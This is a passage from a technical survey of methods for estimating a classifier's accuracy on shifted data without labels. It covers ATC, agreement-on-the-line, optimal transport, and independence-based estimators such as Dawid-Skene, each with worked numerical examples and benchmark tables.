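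The proof requires the inputs within each group to stay the same. If the reliable feature ranges only from 1 to 2.2 in the target, the classifier is wrong on 83% of conflicting inputs, but only 58% of them fall below the threshold. With 60% conflicting inputs, the true error is 50%, but ATC estimates it at 35%. The target no longer contains the easy inputs, including some of the low-scoring correct ones that used to offset the high-scoring mistakes. Garg and colleagues identify such changes in the support, the range of possible inputs, as a reason ATC overestimates accuracy.

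### Familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input

In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text data, after temperature scaling on the source data. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The ATC figures use negative entropy. Nonliving-26 groups ImageNet object classes into 26 broader classes, and the new subpopulations are kinds of object within those broader classes that were absent from training.

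| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 3.87 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Nonliving-26, same subpopulations | 16.14 | 15.58 | 16.63 | 10.26 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 18.26 |

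ATC was the most accurate method in every row, and on natural ImageNet shifts it was accurate enough for most practical purposes. But it was off by 18 points on new subpopulations in Nonliving-26. A network that learned "vehicle" from cars and buses has no source examples showing how its confidence on tractors relates to its accuracy on them. ATC was also off by 10 points on Nonliving-26 when the kinds of object stayed the same, so new subpopulations are not the only source of error.

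Temperature scaling on the source guarantees nothing about the target, but on natural ImageNet shifts it reduced the error of average confidence from 18.13 to 6.02 points. The source calibration carried over better than the counterexample would suggest, though not as fully as the method needs.

Later tests on other kinds of data have been less favourable. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find ships and buoys in radar echoes. They trained each network on a single recording of about a minute at sea and tested it on 70 others, made hourly in varying sea conditions. They averaged the estimation errors so that recordings with high and low true error counted equally. On the two-class task, average confidence was off by 32 points, DoC by 31 and ATC by 27. All three methods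 mostly underestimated the error, and they did worst on the recordings where the networks failed most often.

### Ranking models is easier than estimating accuracy

*ODP-Bench* is a much broader comparison, covering 10 methods, 29 target data sets and 1,444 trained models. It measures how well each method ranks the models by accuracy on a given target, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right, 0 if it is unrelated to the true order and −1 if it is exactly reversed.

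Ranking models correctly requires much less than estimating their accuracies correctly. Suppose three models have accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% on the target, and average confidences of 80%, 85% and 90%. Average confidence overestimates their accuracies by 20 to 30 points but still ranks them correctly, as would any measure that rises with accuracy across the models. Overconfidence can change the ranking only if it differs between models. For example, if the least accurate model had an average confidence of 95%, it would rank first.

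This explains how a method based on agreement between networks could rank models well on RxRx1, a dataset of microscope images of cells, even though the networks were poorly calibrated there. The correlation was 0.979 on RxRx1, compared with 0.926 on ImageNet-R, where the calibration error was much lower. *ODP-Bench* concludes that agreement does not necessarily need calibration to be useful for predicting performance. This is true of ranking models, but it does not show that the agreement rates could have been used directly as estimates of accuracy.

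| Target data set | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new pictures collected like the originals) | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| RxRx1 (cells from new experiments) | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| iWildCam (camera-trap pictures from new locations) | 0.669 | 0.508 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.392 | 0.162 |
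| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | 0.052 | −0.530 |

Most methods ranked models well under artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, but many failed on natural shifts. None of the ten methods exceeded 0.7 in the iWildCam row, which is discouraging for the conservation group.

The worst results came from targets that, like the last two rows, contain only the subgroup on which networks usually do worst. *ODP-Bench* suggests that misleading features cause these failures. Most blond people in the CelebA training pictures are women, and networks confidently classify blond men as not blond. When the benchmark split PACS into single classes, which creates subgroups without such a feature, five methods still had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

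The toy model for ATC also contains a misleading feature, but ATC estimates accuracy exactly there because every mistake has lower confidence than every prediction on which the two features match. A threshold can use that ordering, but it may not hold in real networks, where a mistake about a blond man can have higher confidence than many correct predictions about women.

### Using the spread of predictions over classes

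Confidence scores don't show which classes the network predicts. Under distribution shift, a network may confidently give most inputs the same label, such as labelling nearly every snowy picture a hare. If the evaluator knows roughly how common each class is, a mismatch between those frequencies and the predicted ones is a warning.

Zang and colleagues explain why average confidence can underestimate a network's error. Average confidence can be seen as measuring the mismatch between the network's probabilities and a set of labels. It uses the network's own predicted labels, which give the smallest possible mismatch. The alternative Zang and colleagues propose takes labels in the proportions found in the training data and matches them to the network's outputs in the way that minimises the average mismatch. This minimum, known as the optimal transport distance, is the estimated error.

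For example, suppose half the training echoes come from ships and half from waves. In rough seas, a detector labels 90 of 100 echoes "wave" and 10 "ship", always with confidence 0.95. Average confidence implies an error of 5%. The alternative must assign 50 "ship" labels, so 40 of the echoes that the detector called waves receive one at a cost of 0.95 each. The other 60 cost 0.05 each, and the estimated error is

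(40 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.05) / 100 = 41%.

If half the new echoes come from ships, the detector has missed at least 40 of them, and 41% is a sensible estimate of its error rate. If only 10 come from ships, the detector may be almost perfect, which would make the estimate far too high. The method assumes that class shares have not changed, which cannot be confirmed from the outputs.

In the radar experiments, this method reduced the estimation error on the two-class task from about 30 points to 3.8, and a version with a threshold like ATC's reduced it to 2.2. Zang and colleagues assume that class shares stay roughly constant in their setting. When class shares change, related methods can rank models in almost the reverse of their true order. In *ODP-Bench*, an earlier transport method had rank correlations of −0.92 on CelebA and −0.96 on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds,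 where both targets contain a single class.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, combine confidence and spread in one number without fixing the class shares exactly. They write the network's probabilities as a matrix P with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of k classes, and compute

‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) · n),

where ‖P‖*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix extends in each of several independent directions. With four inputs and two classes, the result is 1 if the network is certain every time and predicts each class twice. It falls to 0.71 if the network is certain every time but always predicts the same class, and to 0.5 if it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every input. Average confidence would be 1 in both of the first two cases.

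Deng and colleagues measured how well a straight line relates each score to a fixed network's accuracy across many shifted data sets. Averaged over their image collections, the line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy for the nuclear norm, 89% for ATC and 86% for average confidence. To convert the nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate, they fitted the line on artificially corrupted images with known labels. Several natural data sets fell close to that line, which is evidence that the relation can hold beyond the corrupted images, but using it on a new data set assumes that it holds there too.

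The nuclear norm also ranked models better than ATC overall, with an average correlation of 0.883 against 0.760, although ATC was slightly ahead on the ImageNet targets. These correlations depend heavily on which models are included. On ImageNet-V2, the nuclear norm had a correlation of 0.939 for the models that Deng and colleagues collected but only 0.260 for the 109 models in *ODP-Bench*.

A wide spread of predictions across classes suggests high accuracy only if the true classes are also spread out. If most examples belong to a few classes, an accurate classifier's predictions will be concentrated in those classes too, which can make it look inaccurate. When Deng and colleagues made some classes much rarer than others, the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most frequent one, while average confidence and DoC kept their relation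 to accuracy. On iWildCam, where some species are far more common than others, ranking models by the spread of their predictions alone gave a correlation of −0.415 with accuracy, compared with 0.912 for average confidence.

### Evaluators trained on many labelled shifts

A second model can learn the relation between shifts and accuracy from examples, instead of relying on a chosen formula. It trains on many labelled, shifted data sets, each paired with a description of the shift and the accuracy a classifier achieved. It then predicts the accuracy on a new, unlabelled data set from the description of its shift alone.

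Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, built such an evaluator for image classifiers and for language models that translate questions into database queries. They generated about 2.5 million images and 3.4 million queries, and drew 30,000 subsets from them to represent different shifts. They described each shift with three measures of distance between a model's internal representations of its training data and of the new data. The evaluator also learns, for each model, a short list of numbers recording how it tends to respond to shifts.

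On models absent from its training, the evaluator's estimates were off by an average of 3.8 points for images and 3.7 for database queries. DoC was off by about 16 points on both tasks and ATC by about 17.6. The evaluator uses additional labels, because Pham and colleagues adapt it to a new model by measuring that model's accuracy on some of the labelled subsets. Averaging the new model's accuracy on the most similar labelled data sets gave an error of about 10 points, so the additional labels account for some of the improvement over DoC and ATC, and learning how to use them accounts for the rest.

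Relying on the evaluator means assuming that the new shift resembles those in its training data, in the sense that similar descriptions go with similar accuracies. The descriptions contain no target labels, so two targets with the same inputs and different labels receive the same estimate, as the impossibility result requires. The training data may also make the evaluator especially likely to miss changes in what a label means. Pham and colleagues changed the lighting, background, camera angle or weather in their images and removed any whose label no longer seemed to fit, so the training images include no examples of such changes.

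Garg and colleagues tested a simpler learned method on shifts unlike its training examples. They took Living-17, which groups ImageNet's animals into 17 broad classes, and used labelled shifts with familiar kinds of animal to fit a line that converts DoC estimates into accuracies. On new kinds of animal, the line reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC, which used no labelled shifts, had an error of 10.2 points.

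## Predicting accuracy from agreement across many networks

The conservation group may have trained dozens of networks while looking for a good one. It knows each network's accuracy on labelled summer pictures, and it can count how often any two agree on summer and on winter pictures. Baek, Jiang and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that these figures are often enough to predict every network's target accuracy to within a few points. Their method builds on a pattern that other researchers had found using target labels.

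### Accuracy-on-the-line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy. On many shifts, the points lay close to a single line. Target accuracy was often well below source accuracy, but could be predicted closely from it. Changing a model's architecture, settings, training time or number of training examples moved it along the same line.

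The line is straightest after a probit transform of both accuracies. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%, so the transform stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Accuracy-on-the-line means that one slope a and one intercept b fit all the models:

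Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

For 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996). On fMoW, where the source satellite images date from 2002 to 2013 and the target images from 2016 to 2018, R² was 0.984. But there was no line on the tissue slides of Camelyon17, where networks with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

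Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple model. There are two equally common classes, whose inputs are normally distributed around the points μ and −μ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 has a source accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its probit is θ·μ/σ. The shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. The probit of the target accuracy is then

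(α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ).

The first term is the source probit times α/γ, a factor that is the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so θ·Δ is close to zero. In d dimensions, the absolute value of the second term is at most (β/γσ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/d) with probability at least 1 − δ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 95% source accuracy has a target accuracy of about 87.5%.

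The argument fails if Δ is related to the classifiers, for instance because someone chose the target to defeat them or because their pretraining data resembled the target. It also fails if the spread of the inputs changes shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of variation as the pictures.

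### Agreement on the same line

Drawing the accuracy line for a new target requires labels, so Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement rates of pairs of networks, with the source rate on one axis and the target rate on the other. They studied more than 20 shifts and hundreds of independently trained networks. The agreement rates formed a line on the shifts where the accuracies did, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and were scattered on the shifts where the accuracies were scattered. The table gives the fitted lines for some of the shifts. CIFAR-10.2 is a new set of pictures collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10.

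| Target | Slope: accuracy | Slope: agreement | Intercept: accuracy | Intercept: agreement | R²: accuracy | R²: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| fMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
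| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

The GDE concerns runs of a single training procedure, so it does not imply this pattern. Baek and colleagues compared networks with different architectures, and even networks from successive stages of one training run. For most of these pairs, the agreement rate differed from the average accuracy on both source and target, yet the agreement rates still fell on the line. If the two lines coincide, with shared slope *a*, then the gap between a pair's average accuracy and its agreement rate on the probit scale is *a* times as large on the target as on the source. The source gap can be any size, and the evaluator can measure it with source labels.

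### The estimation procedure

The simpler of Baek and colleagues' two estimators, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. For every pair of networks, measure the agreement rate on source inputs and on unlabelled target inputs.
3. Take the probits of all the agreement rates and fit a line by least squares, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
4. Estimate each network's target accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

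Take a network with 60% source accuracy on fMoW. Its probit is 0.253, and the agreement line gives

0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121,

which corresponds to a target accuracy of 54.8%. The accuracy line, which requires target labels, gives 0.952 × 0.253 − 0.163 = 0.078, or 53.1%. Using agreement instead of labels costs 1.7 points here. It costs more on CIFAR-10.2, where a network with 95% source accuracy should reach 87.6% according to the agreement line and 83.6% according to the accuracy line.

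The other estimator, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own agreement rate on the target. For any pair, it sets the average probit of the two target accuracies equal to

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · (average Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)).

Suppose two networks are each right on 60% of source inputs, and agree on 65% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs. With a slope of 0.954, the formula gives 0.253 + 0.954 × (0.253 − 0.385) = 0.127, which corresponds to a target accuracy of about 55%. With one pair, we can estimate only an average for the two networks, but with three or more networks, we have enough equations to solve for each one's accuracy.

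The table compares the average absolute error of the estimates, in percentage points, with the errors of ATC and the raw agreement rate on the target.

| Target | ALine-D | ATC | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 | 0.27 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

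ALine-D was usually the most accurate method, although ATC did better on ImageNet-V2 and average confidence did slightly better on iWildCam, with an error of 4.46 points. ALine-D's advantage over ATC was clearest for weak networks, whose accuracy ATC tends to estimate poorly. Fewer than 15 networks were generally enough for ALine-D, and snapshots from a single training run gave errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 (another new version of CIFAR-10) and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

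### What a good linear fit can confirm

Predicting accuracy this way depends on the assumption that, on this particular target, the networks' accuracies lie on the same line as their agreement rates. The evaluator can see whether the agreement rates form a line, but needs target labels to check whether the accuracies lie on it.

Baek and colleagues suggest checking the linear fit of the agreement rates before trusting an estimate, and they consider this warning an advantage over methods that give none. The check would have rejected both Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The rejection of Camelyon17 is useful because the two fitted lines there are almost identical, yet neither predicts an individual network's accuracy well. Both give a target accuracy of about 75% for a network with 95% source accuracy, but the actual target accuracies of such networks vary widely.

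A good fit, however, does not show where the accuracy line is. Baek and colleagues repeated the fog experiment with linear models, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests. The accuracies of all these classifiers lay on the same line as those of the neural networks. For several kinds of classifier, the agreement rates also formed a line, but its slope and intercept did not match those of the accuracy line. The check would have found a good fit for these classifiers and then given a wrong estimate. It is more trustworthy for neural networks only because their accuracy and agreement lines have coincided on most of the shifts where researchers had labels to compare them. This evidence, like that for the GDE, is a record of past cases. The check also cannot detect a change in what the labels mean, because it uses only inputs and predictions.

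*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) works out when the lines match in a simplified network. The first layer computes fixed random features, and training adjusts only the output layer. The network predicts a number, so disagreement is the average squared difference between two networks' predictions. The inputs are normally distributed, the true relation is linear with some noise, and the shift changes how the inputs vary. The paper compares networks of different widths, in the limit of very large networks and data sets.

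They find that source and target disagreement are related by an exact straight line if a network has more random features than training examples and is trained without a penalty on large weights. This is because only one component of the disagreement depends on the network's width, and the shift multiplies that component by a fixed factor, which becomes the line's slope. Source and target squared error are related by a line with the same slope, but its intercept can differ and depends on the amount of noise in the labels, which is usually unknown. In this model, one can therefore use agreement to estimate how quickly target error rises with source error, but the estimated level of target error can be off by a constant.

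The line is only approximate with a penalty on large weights. There is no line if there are fewer features than training examples, or if the two networks have the same random features and differ only in their training data.

Lee and colleagues also trained these simplified networks on corrupted pictures and on Camelyon17. Disagreement followed a line on every data set, but error did not clearly do so, especially on Camelyon17 and on corrupted pictures from Tiny ImageNet. They attribute this to changes in the relation between inputs and labels, which affect error but not disagreement. These cases would have passed a check that disagreement follows a line. The deep networks Baek and colleagues tested on Camelyon17 failed that check, so it may work better for deep networks than for simplified ones, but no theory yet explains why it should.

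### Fine-tuned foundation models

Many practitioners now start from one large pretrained model and train it briefly on their own data. The resulting networks remain similar, so they may keep agreeing on the target data even as they become less accurate. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making them differ: random starting weights in a new final layer, a different order of training examples, and a different random tenth of the training data. The models included CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and the language models GPT-2 and OPT.

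All three produced agreement rates that lay on a line for CLIP, but only random starting weights reliably made that line match the accuracy line. With the other two, networks agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, so the agreement line was too high. The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, which is accuracy for pictures and sentence pairs and F1 for reading questions.

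| What differs between runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Training examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

An evaluator who changed only the order of the examples would therefore have got a good linear fit on the corrupted pictures but an estimate wrong by more than a third. Networks trained from scratch for many passes through the data are less sensitive to the kind of randomness used. The results also differ from those for the GDE on source data, where separate training sets gave the closest match between disagreement and error, so an evaluator cannot just pick whichever kind of randomness worked best there.

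A further comparison, which used random starting weights and also combined several language models, included only shifts where the agreement line had an R² above 0.95. ALine-D's estimates were off by 2 to 6% of the true score on reading questions, but by 13 to 18% on OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles. For a network with 60% accuracy, an 18% error is about 11 percentage points. The other methods mostly did worse on OfficeHome, but a threshold of 0.95 does not guarantee a precise estimate.

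Fine-tuned versions of OPT, GPT and Llama all lay on one accuracy line and their agreement rates matched it, so the method worked across different pretrained language models. Image models pretrained on different collections can lie on different accuracy lines, and then no single agreement line could describe them all. Agreement was also unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's features can have matching accuracy and agreement lines, although Baek and colleagues had found that linear classifiers trained on raw pixels do not. Whether the lines match therefore does not depend simply on whether the model is a neural network, and nobody has established what it does depend on.

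### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

The accuracy line can also slope downwards. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal by combining wrong training labels with a misleading feature. In one experiment, networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, and the digit's colour usually matched the label. They made some of the labels wrong and trained each network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The target had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that did better on the source also did better on the target when few labels were wrong, but did worse on the target when many were.

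Sanyal and colleagues found the same inverse relation between source and target accuracy in more than 400 networks trained on a version of fMoW in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. It appeared when they applied label noise with probability 0.5 and the networks fitted every label. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when networks stopped short of fitting all the noisy labels. The misleading feature therefore did not reverse the relation by itself, or when combined with noise that the networks had not fully memorised.

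Sanyal and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier that uses some relevant features and m irrelevant ones. To fit a wrong label, the classifier has to give weight to irrelevant features, since the relevant ones point to the correct answer. These weights may do little harm on the source. Now suppose the shift changes only the irrelevant features, and on average pushes them against the classifier's weights. Each push is small, but together they can outweigh the relevant features. For inputs that the classifier labels positive on the source, the probability that the shift reverses the prediction is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

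Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²).

The weights on the m irrelevant features are between τ and M in size, γ is the average push against them, σ measures how much the shift varies, and C is the classifier's highest score on any input. The result requires C to be at most τγm. If every weight is 0.1, γ is 1, σ is 3 and C is 5, the minimum probability is 9% with 60 irrelevant features, 75% with 100, and 99.8% with 200.

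Collecting more data of the same quality may make this worse, because a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and memorising them makes the classifier use more irrelevant features. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

ALine's estimates could still be right if the agreement line also turned downwards. If target agreement instead kept rising with source agreement, the linear fit might look good while the estimates ranked the networks in reverse. Plots of accuracy alone don't show which would happen, and Baek and colleagues left negative correlations for later work. Even without target labels, an evaluator can estimate how noisy the training labels are by having people recheck a sample of them.

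### Whether the benchmarks are representative

The evidence for ALine comes from past shifts, so its strength depends on how researchers chose them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift can show whether a model relies on misleading features. Under those conditions, source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Yet they do in most leading benchmarks, which suggests that the shifts leave the misleading features mostly intact. If so, accuracy-on-the-line has often succeeded on shifts where networks' shortcuts still worked. The benchmarks would then be weak evidence about shifts in which a shortcut stops working, though they could still be realistic, since many real shifts may be equally mild.

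Even when the line for a whole target is positive, the line for part of that target can be negative. Suppose network A is right on 70% of winter pictures without snow and 50% of those with snow, and network B, which is better on the source, is right on 90% and 40%. If 40% of the pictures show snow, A's overall accuracy is 62% and B's is 70%. B is better on the target as a whole, as the line would predict, but worse on the pictures with snow. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks and found coherent groups of examples, sometimes more than half of the target, on which networks with higher source accuracy had lower accuracy. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article on this work, gives the example of chest X-ray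 models that improved overall but did worse on patients with pleural conditions.

The search looks for subsets where the pattern breaks, so it shows that such subsets exist but not how often a new target will consist mainly of one. Targets that researchers assembled from difficult cases suggest what would happen if one did. The agreement method in *ODP-Bench* uses agreement-on-the-line. It ranked models almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2, but on ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures that a leading classifier had got wrong, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.197 with the true order.

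## Inferring accuracy from agreement when errors are independent

Unlike ALine, which needs labelled source data and relies on a record of past shifts, an older method estimates the accuracies of several classifiers from their predictions on the target alone. It assumes that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true label, one classifier's mistakes carry no information about another's. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed it for medical records, where several observers may note different answers to the same question about a patient and nobody knows the right one. If the observers err independently, they can agree more often than chance only because their answers depend on the true one, so their agreement shows how accurate each observer is.

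### Three classifiers and three equations

Take two classes, and suppose each classifier is equally accurate on both. Classifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Doubling both sides and subtracting one gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

The factor 2a − 1 is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. A single pair gives one equation with two unknowns, so an agreement rate of 74% could come from accuracies of 90% and 80%, or of 100% and 74%. A third classifier brings the count to three equations and three unknowns. Write c₁₂ for 2 × agreement − 1 between classifiers 1 and 2, and likewise for the other pairs. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels the factors of classifiers 2 and 3:

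(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose the conservation group has three networks with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, which it doesn't know. It observes agreement rates of 74% between networks 1 and 2, 66% between 1 and 3, and 62% between 2 and 3. The values of c are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

(2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The square root is 0.8, so a₁ = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

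But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. These fit the data equally well, because reversing every classifier's predictions doesn't change how often they agree. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014), which gives the three-classifier formula, excludes this solution by assuming that every classifier beats chance. Assuming this of most of them is enough, because the signs of the c values show which classifiers are on the same side of 50%. The formula also fails if one classifier is only guessing, since its agreement with any other is then 50% whatever the other's accuracy.

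### When all three are wrong together

If we now add pictures that all three networks get wrong, so that these make up 10% of the total, and the networks behave as before on the rest, network 1's accuracy falls to 0.9 × 90% = 81%. The agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, because the networks agree on every added picture.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Formula's estimate after |
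|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 70% | 63% | 74.0% |

Adding the pictures lowered the networks' accuracies but raised the formula's estimates of them. If all three networks had instead been right on the added pictures, their accuracies would be 91%, 82% and 73%, the agreement rates would be the same, and the estimates would be within about a percentage point of the truth. The formula counts the extra agreement as extra accuracy, which is correct only if the networks are right on the added pictures, and the group can't tell from the agreement rates whether they are.

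*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) shows that when only two of the three classifiers are positively dependent, the formula overestimates both of them and underestimates the third. Suppose the three networks have their original accuracies, but networks 2 and 3 share some mistakes and agree on 72% of pictures instead of 62%. The formula then puts network 1 at 80%, network 2 at 91% and network 3 at 77%, which ranks the best network below one that is 10 points less accurate.

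Platanios and colleagues tried to relax the independence assumption. As shown earlier, the disagreement rate of two classifiers in a two-class problem is the sum of their error rates minus twice the rate at which both err, whether or not their errors are independent. Similar equations hold for larger groups. With N classifiers there are 2ᴺ − N − 1 agreement rates but 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and each group, so infinitely many solutions fit. They choose the solution whose joint error rates are closest to what independence would predict.

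They tested this on NELL, a system that collects facts from the web. Four classifiers judged whether a noun phrase belonged to a category such as "city", using its spelling, the adjectives and verbs that occur with it, and the phrases around it. Their errors were far from independent. On average, the rate at which two classifiers erred together differed from the product of their error rates by about eight times that product. The three-classifier formula was off from the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average and returned some impossible values. The least dependent solution, using all four classifiers, was off by only 0.5 points and ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. On a brain-scan task, it was off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 with four.

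Despite these encouraging results, preferring solutions with little dependence still relies on an assumption about the errors. In the example with the added pictures, a solution with no dependence fits the three agreement rates perfectly, so the method would choose it and return the same wrong estimate of 90%.

### Unequal classes and independent views

A classifier is rarely equally accurate on both classes. Suppose 10% of pictures contain an animal, and each of three networks independently detects half of the animals and never raises a false alarm. Each network is right on 95% of pictures, and any two agree on 95%, mostly because both correctly label the empty pictures. The symmetric formula converts this agreement rate into an accuracy of 97.4%. The implied error of 2.6% is about half the true error of 5%, even though the errors are conditionally independent.

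Dawid and Skene's model avoids this problem by giving each observer a separate error rate for each true answer. It fits these rates with the EM algorithm, which uses the current rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each patient, then uses those probabilities to update the rates, and repeats. Dawid and Skene call this slow but sure, though it guarantees only a solution that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one.

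Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, solve the two-class case more directly. They code the predictions as +1 and −1 and use covariances instead of agreement rates, which removes the agreement that arises because both classifiers favour the same answer. If classifiers i and j are conditionally independent, their covariance is

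(1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1),

where π is a classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, and b is the share of inputs in class +1 minus the share in class −1. This has the same product form as before, so three classifiers determine the factors 2π − 1 up to a common multiplier. To find b, Jaffe and colleagues subtract each classifier's mean prediction and average the product of the results for three classifiers at a time, which gives

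−2b(1 − b²)(2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(2π_k − 1).

In the animal example, each covariance is 0.09 and the triple average is 0.072. Solving the equations gives the correct values, 10% animals and a detection rate of 50%. The method requires independent draws from the target, conditional independence in pairs and triples, and more than half of the classifiers to beat chance. With more than two classes, Jaffe and colleagues prove that averages and covariances of this kind cannot in general determine every error rate, so any method needs information from triples or larger groups.

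In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) assume independence within the data instead of between classifiers. Each input must have three parts, called views, that are independent given the label. For the conservation group, these might be a picture, a sound recording and a footprint of the same animal. A single model scores each view separately and adds the scores, so the three scores replace the outputs of three classifiers. Steinhardt and Liang prove that unlabelled target data determine the model's average loss, a graded measure of error, however different the target is from the training data. The number of examples required depends on the number of classes but not on the size of the inputs or the model. No number of examples is enough if the views carry no information about the label.

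This method has a more general form of the ambiguity between 90% and 10%. It can find the classes but not their labels, so it reports the lowest loss that any assignment of labels would give. Steinhardt and Liang call this the optimistic risk, and it equals the true risk only if the model's classes match the real ones.

Conditional independence can fail even for separate views. Fox cubs leave smaller footprints than adults and make different sounds, so a small footprint from a fox makes a cub's call more likely. Steinhardt and Liang show that the views only need to be independent given a finer category, such as "fox cub", if the model's scores can be extended to distinguish the finer categories. They tested their algorithm on images built to satisfy conditional independence exactly, taking every third pixel from each of three different pictures of the same handwritten digit. Their estimates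 stayed accurate as they dimmed the images. This confirms that the algorithm works when its assumption holds, but gives no evidence that ordinary images satisfy the assumption, which Steinhardt and Liang call the most restrictive part of their framework.

### Which kinds of dependence leave a trace

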